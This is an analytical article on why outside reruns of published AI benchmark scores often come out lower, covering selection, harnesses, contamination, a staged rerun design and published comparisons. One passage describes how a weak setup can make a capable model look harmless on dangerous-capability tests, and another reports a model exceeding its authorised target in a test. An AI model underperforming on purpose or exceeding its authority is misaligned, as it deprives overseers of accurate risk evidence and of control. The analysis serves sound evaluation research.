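Van Aert and van Assen designed a *hybrid* method for this problem in psychology, where journals mostly publish significant results. It assumes that the original was published because it exceeded a known threshold. For any possible true effect θ, the method calculates two probabilities:

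q(original) = P(result ≥ original) / P(result ≥ threshold)

q(replication) = P(result ≥ replication)

The division in the first line accounts for the selection, because results below the threshold would never have appeared. At the true value of θ, each probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The method therefore picks the θ at which the probabilities add up to 1, their expected total.

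In the worked example, the effect was 0.490 in the original study and 0.164 in the replication, which had twice as many participants. An ordinary weighted average of the two is 0.270 and is statistically significant (p = 0.0375). The hybrid estimate is 0.103 and isn't close to significant. It is lower than even the replication's estimate because the original only just passed the significance threshold, and a large true effect would usually have passed it by more.

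The ordinary average can badly mislead when the original is large and the replication small. In one such case, it falsely indicated an effect 55% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. The hybrid method kept the rate at 2.5%, but it is unstable when the original barely passed the threshold. In the worked example, its 95% interval runs from −1.109 to 0.428, far wider than the replication's own interval.

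The method can be adapted to benchmark scores if the developer published the score because it beat a rival's. Suppose the rival scored 77.5%, the original is 78%, a single rerun gives 74%, and run noise is 1.5 points. The original and the rerun average 76%, while the hybrid estimate is 74.3%. If ten reruns average 74%, the hybrid estimate is 74.1%, so the original hardly matters. Another benchmark run is usually much cheaper than another psychology study, so it will often be simpler to run the test several more times and ignore the original.

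The assumption about the threshold also fits AI scores less well. In psychology, the threshold was usually p = 0.05. A developer who published the best of several runs had no fixed threshold, and applying the method with the wrong threshold would give the wrong correction.

### Could the original test have detected the gain?

*Small telescopes* (2015), by Uri Simonsohn, evaluates replications by testing whether the effect in the new data is large enough for the original study to have detected it. The title compares the original study to a telescope. If someone claims to have found a planet with a telescope too small to see it, the claim is doubtful even if a planet is there.

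Simonsohn's benchmark is the effect size that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication's effect is significantly smaller than that, the original study was too small to provide real evidence. He recommends a replication about 2.5 times as large as the original.

This is useful for claims that one model beats another. Wang found that when two models answer the same items once each, the difference between their scores usually has about the same standard error as one model's score. For a model scoring 74% on 500 items, that standard error is 2.0 points, and a test of that size has a one-in-three chance of detecting a true lead of 3.0 points. Suppose a developer claims a four-point lead from such a test, and an outside group finds a lead of 0.5 points on 1,250 new items, with a standard error of 1.2. The outside group's result is about two standard errors below 3.0,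 so the original test was probably too small to detect whatever lead the model has.

Such a result undermines the original evidence but doesn't show whether the developer picked the best of several runs or made a single run and got lucky. The method also can't replace the prediction-interval test, because on a large benchmark a true lead of two points could be easy to detect even if the original score was inflated by one point.

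### What finance does when the number of attempts is known

Investors have a similar problem with backtests, which measure how a trading strategy would have performed on past prices. An analyst can test thousands of strategies in an afternoon and present the best one. Analysts usually judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which divides its average return above that of a safe investment by how much that excess return varies.

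Bailey and Lopez de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct this measure for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The winner has to beat the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would be expected to reach, instead of beating zero. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) gives that threshold as

√V × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

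Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the attempts, Z(p) is the value below which a share p of results on a bell curve fall, γ is about 0.577, and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets is a quick approximation to c(k). For ten attempts, it gives 1.57, and the exact value is 1.54.

An AI developer could publish the same two figures. If it disclosed that it had tried 20 prompts whose scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, readers would know that luck alone could lift the best score by up to 3.7 points above the average. Subtracting the full 3.7 points would be too harsh, however. The financial formula attributes all the variation between strategies to luck because it assumes that none of them works, whereas prompts do differ in quality.

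The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, so 20 slight rewordings of one prompt should count as fewer than 20 attempts. A developer that saved its results could measure how correlated the attempts' scores were, but an outside group with only the published score could not.

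## What else can make a rerun come out lower, and how can the causes be separated?

The tests in the previous section depend on the rerun measuring the same thing as the original, which it often doesn't. An outside group may reach the model through a different company's servers, cut off its answers too early, or grade them with stricter code. Each of these can lower the score even if the developer ran the evaluation once and published the result.

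### How much innocent differences can matter

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. Where they could, they varied one setting at a time and recorded how much the score changed. The table lists some of their largest effects alongside figures that Epoch AI measured or collected from developers.

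| What differed | Model and test | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | 6 points |
| Scaffold | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 11 |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | 15 |
| Programming interface | MiniMax's model, tau-bench | 23 |
| Sampling settings | Primus-Merged, CyberMetric | 40 |
| Marking rule | Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | 80 |
| Token limit | GPT-5.4, SecEval | 81 |
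| Signal that ends the answer | Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | 86 |

The 6 points in the first row are within the noise of a 198-item test. The last four rows are worst cases. For example, the choice of marking rule changed the scores of eight of the ten models, but the median change was only 1.3 points, and only one or two scores fell sharply.

A collapsed score is usually easy to explain once someone reads the outputs. SecEval limited each answer to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every question returned an error message. The marking code searched those messages for answer letters and occasionally found the right one, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%. RedSage-Bench ended each answer at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 produced one in its reasoning before it had answered.

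Smaller differences in configuration are harder to notice. The paper that introduced CyberMetric specifies a temperature of 1.0, but the released code in effect always picks the most likely next word. For Primus-Merged, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, switching between these settings changed 274 of the 500 answers from correct to incorrect or the reverse. An outside group that followed the paper and one that ran the code could both fairly claim to have used the documented configuration.

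Epoch AI thinks the largest source of variation is the company that serves the model, especially for open models, which many companies offer. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers. Some providers returned errors when busy, sent back empty or truncated answers, or enforced lower token limits than they advertised. One provider didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at all three levels. The problems were worse for newer models, which outside groups most want to test.

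Excluded items can change a score only by a limited amount, which is easy to calculate. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a model scored 75% on those 477 tasks, its score on all 500 would be between 71.6% and 76.2%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. The exclusion could explain a drop of at most 3.4 points in a rerun on all 500 tasks.

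Excluding *answers* can matter far more. On one task in the audit, the marking code excluded any answer it couldn't read. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, and scored 100%. Counting the unreadable answers as wrong lowers the score to 0.2%.

The model may also have changed. A provider can update a model without renaming it, and outsiders can't see what the update did. James Zou, who worked on a Stanford study of changes in ChatGPT's behaviour, told Fortune (2023) that nobody outside the company knew how the network or its training data had changed. This effect has no typical size. In the Llama 4 case, the leaderboard entry and the downloadable model ranked 30 places apart.

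Faults in a rerun's setup don't average out over many reruns, because most of them lower scores. For example, a fault may leave an answer empty, and an empty answer is never correct. A developer has also usually had more time than an outsider to find the faults in its own setup. If most of a developer's scores fall when others rerun the evaluations, the cause could therefore be selection or faults in the reruns.

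### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar two-dimensional games that a model has to work out without instructions. The score compares the model's performance, including how many actions it needs, with people's. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The same day, the foundation that runs the benchmark published that score and another of 62.7%.

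The two scores come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, every model gets the same simple interface and chooses which notes to carry from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

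| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An outside group repeating the 99.9% run with the Standard harness would score at least 37 points lower, even if luck, test-set tuning and contamination had not raised the original score. The effect of the harness also depends on the other settings. When both harnesses run at the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it.

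Both headline figures are the highest of six scores. With the Standard harness, more effort mostly led to higher scores, so the maximum setting's lead is probably real. With the Provider Adapter, all six scores are within about 3 points, and high effort scored better than maximum effort. Luck therefore probably raised the 99.9% a little, but that score is only 1.6 points above the average of the six.

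Readers who compare models need to know which harness each score used. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. Under that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large lead. The 99.9% figure is useful to someone who will use Astra with those memory features. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

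### The launch table that OpenAI revised

OpenAI's announcement of Astra also changed after publication. OpenAI posted it shortly after 2 p.m., withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon. It gave shifting explanations for the withdrawal but said the benchmark figures weren't the reason. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* and found that five metrics had changed. Some changed again by the next evening.

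| Metric | Model | First version | Republished | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (internal version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

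OpenAI told Forlini that scores on most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run. The company said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its "best estimate of available model performance".

That explanation fits some of the changes. The percentages on FrontierMath, a mathematics test, all match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so Fable 5.1 apparently went from 36 solved problems to 32 and then to 34. On a test that small, a single run at 83% can have up to about 6 points of run noise, and two runs could easily differ by four problems. For ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, OpenAI said the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't use and that the company might restore the 5.5%.

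The hallucination rates are harder to explain as ordinary run noise. Both models' rates fell by 2 to 3 points and then returned exactly to their first values, which suggests that something they shared changed, such as the marking or the question set. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document released with Astra omitted the number of questions in this test. Without that number, readers can't calculate a standard error.

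Reuel and Hardy also said that companies can quickly rerun evaluations under different conditions to get better numbers for marketing. The direction of the changes doesn't show whether that happened here. The republished version made Astra look better on hallucinations and mathematics and raised its coding score from 57.7% to 57.9%, but it also raised Sol's ExploitBench score and two Anthropic models' scores on a health test.

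The announcement did disclose one selection rule, that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". That rule may explain another revision. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, the score ARC Prize measured at maximum effort. The published score is 99.9%, which ARC Prize measured at high effort. OpenAI may simply have replaced the maximum-effort score with the highest score at any effort level.

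Anyone planning a rerun should save a dated copy of the original table, because the published scores may change. If an outside group had measured a hallucination rate of 4.2%, its result would have matched the first version of Astra's result but been twice the rate in the second. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common before a launch, but companies should report what changed in the test when they revise a score.

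### A rerun in four stages

An outside group can separate many of these causes by changing one part of the evaluation at a time.

In stage 1, the group runs the documented configuration on the same items about ten times and saves every answer. It then checks how unusual the original score is, using a prediction interval or the percentile test from the previous section. Before it pays for new runs, it can apply other marking rules to the saved answers, which Berriche and colleagues call re-scoring. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the score comes from the marking. Testing a new prompt requires new answers, which add run noise.

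A disclosed prompt that the developer tuned on the test will pass this stage, because the questions are the same. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) make the same point in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* about studies that use language models to label data, where rerunning the reported setup may give similar outputs even though the researcher chose that setup for its result.

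In stage 2, the group lists other prompts, temperatures and scaffolds that a competent evaluator might have used, then tests them. It writes the list before seeing their scores. If stage 1 came out low, one of these configurations may reveal an undocumented setting that restores the original score. If stage 1 matched the original, the group checks where the developer's configuration ranks among them. A configuration picked without looking at scores would beat 19 equally good neighbours only one time in 20. Ranking first doesn't prove that the developer tuned on the test, because careful tuning on other questions would also produce a good prompt.

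A search for the missing setting can also produce a false explanation. Suppose the reruns average 74%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, and the group tries 20 settings that make no difference. The best of them will score about 76.8% by luck. The group should run any setting that seems to close the gap several more times before it accepts the explanation.

In stage 3, the group runs the developer's configuration and its neighbours on new questions of the same kind. The developer's prompt will keep its lead over the neighbours if it is better in general, but will lose it if it was fitted to the old questions. Contamination raises scores on the old questions under most prompts, so if it is the cause, the scores of the developer's configuration and its neighbours should fall together.

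**Stage 4** repeats the same steps on comparison models. If the fresh items are simply harder, the other models' scores will fall too, as described in the section on contamination. The comparison also shows whether a favourable harness raises every model's score. Strands Agents reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with its own harness, compared with a listed score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the two figures are comparable only if they come from the same games. If the claim is correct, Astra's 99.9% may be due more to the kind of harness than to a large lead over rival models.

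The next table shows what each cause predicts. "Holds" means that the score stays where the previous stage left it, apart from noise.

| Cause | Stage 1: same setup, same items | Stage 2: neighbouring setups | Stage 3: fresh items | Stage 4: comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of several runs | Falls by about 1 to 2.5 times the run noise | Holds | Holds | Match their own original scores |
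| Prompt or settings tuned on the test | Holds, apart from run luck | Original setup beats its neighbours | Its lead shrinks | Fall less on fresh items |
| Best of several private variants | Holds, apart from run luck | Holds | Falls a little under every setup | Fall less on fresh items |
| Contamination | Holds | Holds under most setups | Falls under every setup | Clean models fall less |
| Undocumented setting | Falls | One setting restores the score | That setting still helps | Often gain from it too |
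| Fault in the rerun | Falls, often with empty or failed answers | A repair restores the score | Holds | Often fall through the same route |
| Changed model version | Falls | Nothing restores the score | Holds | Match their own original scores |
| Harder fresh items | Holds | Holds | Falls | Fall about as much |

Some of these causes are hard to tell apart. Best-of-k reporting and a changed model both lower the score at stage 1 and leave it there. A drop many times the run noise is more likely to come from a changed model, but a small drop fits both. Private variants and contamination both inflate the score on the old items under any prompt, and only the size of the drop or the developer's records can distinguish them.

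### Splitting up one gap

Suppose the developer's 78% comes from a 500-item test and the staged rerun gives these averages:

| | Old items | Fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's configuration | 76.3% | 72.8% |
| Average of neighbouring configurations | 74.0% | 72.3% |

Comparison models fall by 1.5 points from the old items to the fresh ones. The gap between the original 78% and the 72.8% on fresh items is 5.2 points, and it divides as follows:

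- Run luck: 78 − 76.3 = 1.7 points
- Fit to the old questions: (76.3 − 74.0) − (72.8 − 72.3) = 1.8 points
- Harder fresh items: 1.5 points
- Remaining drop in the neighbouring configurations: (74.0 − 72.3) − 1.5 = 0.2 points

Contamination would appear in the last figure. The developer's prompt also scores 0.5 points higher than neighbouring prompts on fresh items, which is a real advantage if it isn't noise.

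These estimates could well be noise. If run noise is 1.5 points and the group made ten reruns, the 1.7 points of run luck are only 1.1 standard errors. If the developer's prompt and its neighbours give different results on 10% of the items, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the lead on each set and about 2 points for the 1.8-point estimate. On a single benchmark of this size, the four stages can rule out large effects but can't reliably split up a gap of 5 points. To do that, the group would need a much larger test or similar results from several benchmarks.

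Money limits this too. ARC Prize's tests of Astra, at six effort levels with two harnesses, cost about $358,500. Repeating only the maximum-effort run with the Standard harness ten times would cost about $261,000, not including the cost of writing new games. An outside group with less money could repeat the headline setting a few times and run the other settings once on a random sample of items.

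### When the rerun is the wrong number

A rerun can also understate what a model can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's games after the model did badly on the benchmark, and found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol could no longer see its early moves.

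With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted messages with summaries, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported the two changes together, so the effect of each is unknown. It also had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its findings.

ARC Prize kept the official harness plain so that it could compare models under equal conditions. The 13.3% is therefore a legitimate result, but it does not show that a developer's 38.3% was inflated. Before rerunning a developer's model, an outside group can test its setup on a model whose score is well established. If that model also scores too low, the setup is probably at fault.

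Outside groups can select their results too. A large discrepancy gets more attention than a confirmation, and a group that expects inflation may stop looking for bugs once it finds a low score. If run noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the lowest of five runs averages about 1.7 points below the true mean, and the highest averages about the same amount above it. If the developer publishes its best of five runs and the outside group publishes its worst of five, the expected gap is about 3.5 points even when both used identical settings.

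One safeguard is to look for faults without looking at the score. For example, the group can decide in advance to repair the setup only if more than 1% of the answers are empty, truncated or unreadable. It would then make the same repairs whether the score was 70% or 78%.

### Tests on which a low score is good news

Some evaluations measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or create a biological weapon. A high score may require the developer to add safeguards or delay a release, so the developer may prefer a low one. On these evaluations, a rerun is suspicious when it comes out higher than the original.

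Picking the lowest of several runs would produce this pattern, but a developer could lower the score much more by making little effort to get good answers. A weak scaffold, a short token limit or a low reasoning setting can make a capable model look harmless. In the cybersecurity audit, GPT-5.4's 0.3% would have reassured anyone who didn't read the error messages. On ExploitBench, Sol's score more than doubled, to 11.5%, at the higher reasoning level. OpenAI had a fair reason to remove that figure from a table meant for customers, who can't use that level, but it would be relevant in a risk assessment, for example because someone might steal the model.

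In a dangerous-capability test, stage 1 reveals little, because an exact repeat of a weak configuration will confirm its low score. The group should concentrate on stage 2 and look for the strongest configuration a capable attacker could build. If a configuration scores much higher than the developer's did, the developer's result understated the risk, whatever the reason. The group should still repeat the winning configuration on fresh items, because the best score from many attempts is inflated here too.

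A developer can also have mixed incentives. OpenAI's announcement of Astra listed a score of 100% on ExploitBench among the model's achievements, although strong hacking skills are also a risk. If a developer could gain from either a higher or a lower score, the outside group should use a two-sided test. With ten reruns, the original score then has to differ from their average by 2.4 standard deviations, instead of the 1.9 required by a one-sided test.

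A perfect score can only stay the same or get worse in a rerun, and a 99.9% score has almost no room to rise, even if the original result was honest. The same announcement reported that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases in a test where Sol, without production safeguards, had done so 48% of the time. If there are no violations in n independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 100 attempts that is 3%, so a few violations in a larger rerun would not be surprising.

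### The records that would settle most cases

The developer already knows most of what a staged rerun tries to work out. A few records would often answer the question more cheaply.

| Record | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Number of runs and the score of each | Whether the published figure is the best run, the average or the only run |
| Configurations tried, with their scores | How much luck could have added to the winner |
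| Model variants tested on the benchmark | Whether the released model won a private contest |
| Rule for choosing the published result | What an outside group should try to repeat |
| Results and raw answers for every item | Whether the answers or the marking differ |
| Exact model version and date of the runs | Whether the rerun tested the same model |

If a developer made five runs and disclosed all five scores, readers could average them. If it disclosed only that it had published the best of five, readers could use the run noise to estimate the inflation, which is about 1.7 points in the running example.

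Results for each item help the most in separating these causes. Suppose the rerun has 20 fewer correct answers than the original. If it gave empty answers on 20 items that the original solved, the cause is probably a fault. If 60 answers changed from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the cause might be ordinary run noise or a different prompt. Berriche and colleagues also recommend keeping the raw outputs, so anyone can apply another marking rule without running the model again. For tests with secret questions, a developer could share item numbers and marks without revealing the questions.

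None of these records would show whether the test had leaked into the training data, and a developer could leave out runs it did not want to report. A log that the testing software writes automatically is harder to edit than a summary written from memory, but an outside group would still need some reruns to check the records.

### Preregistering before the model exists

In medicine and psychology, many researchers *preregister* their studies. They publish the hypothesis and the analysis plan before they collect the data, so they can't adjust the plan to get the result they want. Thomas and colleagues point out that this works poorly with language models, because a released model is always available. A researcher can try 20 prompts in private, find the one that works, and then preregister it.

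One proposal is to preregister an evaluation of a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher uses current models to settle the procedure, then publishes the full plan with a precise rule for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts.

To test this, they created two labelling tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when the true share was presumably zero. In the other, models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, and should have picked the second day half the time. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

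A hack that worked on one model usually failed on the next, in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews (73.9%) and 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). The team also preregistered an experiment in March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had worked on the model released just before then, six failed on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

However, the diary threshold was very low. If a model flipped a coin for each of 100 pairs, it would pick the second day at least 53 times in 31% of trials. In the published results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the threshold. Among those with a later model to compare, the same configuration crossed again 27% of the time, barely above the 24% rate overall. The hacks in this task therefore seem to have been mostly small flukes or quirks of individual models, which the protocol removes well. The experiment provides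 less evidence about how the protocol handles a strong prompt that misleads many models in the same way.

Nobody has tested the protocol on capability scores. It would suit an independent evaluator, who could first publish the items' source, the prompt, the scaffold, the number of runs and the marking code. The evaluator would then use that setup to test the next major release from any developer. The evaluator couldn't have tuned the setup to that model, and readers would know that the published score was the only one.

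Preregistration would work less well as a promise by the developer. A developer has access to its model long before release, so it can test many variants on the registered setup and release the one that scores highest. Preregistration also doesn't stop the developer from training on the test items, so the evaluator would still need new ones.

A fixed setup may not suit the next model, either. ARC Prize's Standard harness treated every model the same but greatly understated what Astra could do with its own memory features. An evaluator could instead preregister a procedure for adapting the setup, with a limit on the number of attempts and a separate set of items for tuning. It could also commit in advance to publishing results under two conditions, one standard and one chosen by the developer.

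## What have reruns of published scores found?

The published comparisons of original scores with reruns are much simpler than the four-stage design. Most set one score from a developer beside one from an outside group. The two that cover several developers seem to disagree. One found that systematic overestimation is rare, and the other found that developers' scores are 5 points too high on average.

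### Eight developers on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI had already run models from eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. It took the best-performing model from each developer and looked up its published score. Seven of the scores came from the developers' own papers, blog posts or model pages. Mistral hadn't published one for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed.

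| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 points | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
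| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by its own standard error. No gap exceeds one standard error, so none is statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that most published scores agree closely with its own and that systematic overestimation seems rare. It added that a developer could raise a GPQA score by taking a majority vote over many answers, but found no evidence that any had.

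Epoch AI tested each model separately, but eight small gaps could still form a pattern when combined. Six of the eight published scores are above Epoch AI's, and chance alone would put six or more above about 14% of the time. The average gap is 0.7 points. Dividing each gap by its standard error, adding the results and dividing by √8 gives a z-score of 0.72, for a one-sided p-value of 0.24. The combined result agrees with Epoch AI's. Without Mistral, whose figure isn't a self-report, the average gap rises to 1.1 points and the p-value falls to 0.13, which is still not statistically significant.

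### Could this comparison have found a small inflation?

The standard errors were 2.0 to 3.2 points, so Epoch AI's test would flag a published score only if it was at least about 4 to 6 points too high. Best-of-k reporting would rarely add that much on a benchmark of this size.

The standard errors are also larger than they should be for this comparison, because they include noise from the choice of questions. With 198 questions, run noise can't exceed 3.6 points in a single run or 0.9 points in an average of 16 runs, the number Epoch AI makes for most models on this test. All eight of Epoch AI's standard errors are at least twice the 0.9-point limit. For Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they match the usual formula for a single run, which covers both kinds of noise. The other five are 14 to 24% lower than the formula gives, about what we would expect if averaging removed most of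 the run noise and left the noise from the choice of questions.

The developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, so that second kind of noise cancels out. The five lower figures imply that a single run has run noise of 1.4 to 2.4 points. If each published score came from one run, and the remaining three models are about as noisy as the others, the average gap of 0.7 points has a standard error of 0.7 points.

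If all eight developers had published the best of five runs, the average gap should have been about 2 points, so the table is modest evidence against that. Publishing the better of two runs would have produced a gap of about 1 point, which fits the table as well as no selection does. Without Mistral, the average is 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.8, which puts best-of-five reporting only about one standard error away. I would not read much into the difference between the averages with and without Mistral, because it depends on a single model. The table rules out large gaps but provides little evidence about small ones.

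Better error bars wouldn't reveal whether contamination, or a prompt tuned on these 198 questions, had raised both scores. The table also includes only each developer's best model, so it leaves out the 10-point gap Epoch AI had found on this test for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The 194 matched pairs

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship programme SPAR, covers many more scores. Sam Donahue, a SPAR fellow, wanted to know how far Chinese models lag behind American ones and whether developers' own scores distort the answer. He collected 194 pairs of scores, each pair from a developer and an independent evaluator who had tested the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval from 3.5 to 6.6.

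SPAR's *How We Built This* describes how Donahue found the pairs. LLM Stats, a website that collects developers' announcements, supplied 2,315 scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models through their public interfaces under standard conditions, supplied 5,031, and Epoch AI's database supplied another 353 from mixed sources. The same model often has different names in different sources, so a language model grouped the names and rated its confidence in each match. If its confidence was below 0.85, it repeated the matching three times, and Donahue accepted the match automatically only if all three attempts agreed. He matched benchmarks the same way. A final check compared the prompts, scoring and tools, using a language model where the sources didn't record them.

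Individual gaps vary widely. If the interval treats the 194 pairs as independent, its width implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. The distribution also has a long tail of large positive gaps, so the typical gap is probably smaller than the mean. SPAR illustrates the method with a model that scored 83.7% by its developer's measurement and 83.5% by Artificial Analysis's, and calls that 0.2-point gap typical of the overall mean. The gap is far below the mean of 5.0, but it could be close to that of an ordinary pair, which may explain SPAR's description.

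The pairs aren't independent, because they come from only 15 benchmarks and many share a developer. If gaps on the same benchmark had a correlation of 0.2, the 194 pairs would carry about as much information as 57 independent ones, and the interval would run from roughly 2 to 8 points, still clearly above zero.

Donahue found no significant difference between American and Chinese developers. The project's home page gives a p-value of 0.29 for this comparison, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. But the gaps vary so much that a real difference of up to about 3 points could easily go undetected.

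SPAR's own audit of the study lists 27 methodological problems. The most serious include a bias towards reasoning variants of models, rough rules for putting scores on a common scale, and arbitrary cutoffs for outliers. One language model, Gemini 3 Flash, did the verification, so its mistakes could be systematic. The sample includes only models that both a developer and an outsider had tested, and the method can't detect training on benchmark data.

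### Why do the two comparisons disagree?

An average gap of 5 points is far too large to be consistent with Epoch AI's table for GPQA Diamond, but both results can be right because they cover different tests. GPQA Diamond is multiple-choice and needs no tools or scaffold, and Epoch AI chose it partly because it was convenient to run. On tests that are harder to set up, a developer can adapt the scaffold and token limit to its own model, while an evaluator such as Artificial Analysis gives every model the same conditions. The previous section showed that such differences can move a score by more than 5 points without luck or selection.

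Reporting the best of several runs probably doesn't explain most of the gap on large tests. With 1.5 points of run noise, a developer would need more than a thousand runs to expect a gain of 5 points. On a 30-problem mathematics test with 6.5 points of noise, three runs would be enough. Checking whether the gaps on Donahue's 15 benchmarks grow with run noise could therefore help separate the two explanations.

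### Published prompts against forty alternatives

*One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) varied only the prompt, which is close to the second stage of the staged rerun. It studied embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search tools use these models to find relevant documents. Many newer models accept a short instruction with each text. The standard leaderboard, MTEB, scores each model with a single instruction per task, which the developer can supply.

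The researchers tested six small open models on eleven tasks. For each task, they had three language models write short instructions, then removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45. They ran every model with every instruction and checked where the published score fell among the results.

Most models' published scores were above the median. For example, Qwen3's published score on a Wikipedia search task was in a small cluster above the main group of results. But the three BGE models, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had published scores far below most of the alternatives on several tasks, including sorting tweets by sentiment.

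Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare the high scores to p-hacking, and note that a developer could cause them innocently by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development. This would fit the pattern, but the prompts in the paper's appendix suggest other explanations. Qwen3, E5 and KaLM come from different developers, yet they used essentially the same published instruction on each of the eleven tasks. Separate searches for each model's best prompt would be unlikely to produce the same wording every time. The models may instead have been trained on these instructions, which would give the instructions an advantage over new ones.

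The alternatives also included some poor prompts. On the task of detecting whether an Amazon review describes something that didn't happen, KaLM scored 0.958 with an instruction that described the task and 0.808 with "Assign a category to this text:". A sensible default will beat the median of such a pool even if nobody chose it for its score. The BGE models scored low for a similar reason. They used the instruction "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages:" for every task, and it is poorly suited to tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a tweet.

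How much a model can gain in the rankings from prompt selection depends on which prompts its rivals use. When one model used its best prompts and its rivals used their worst, any of the six could reach or approach first place. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this as an upper limit, since a developer doesn't control its rivals' prompts on a public leaderboard. When the rivals kept their published prompts, the changes were modest. The paper reports that BGE-large rose from fifth place to third and overtook E5. But in its resampled rankings, BGE-large's average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9, still behind E5 at 3.1. BGE-small improved the most, from 5.6 to 4.2.

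### Two gaps that made news, and one dispute over rankings

The 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 65% claimed against 55% measured, is too large to come from a lucky run. A single run at that level has perhaps 2.4 points of noise, so the best of 100 runs would add only about 6 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to evaluation settings. It used the default temperature and no system prompt, and it told the model to reason before answering but gave it no worked examples. Its account includes no explanation from Anthropic.

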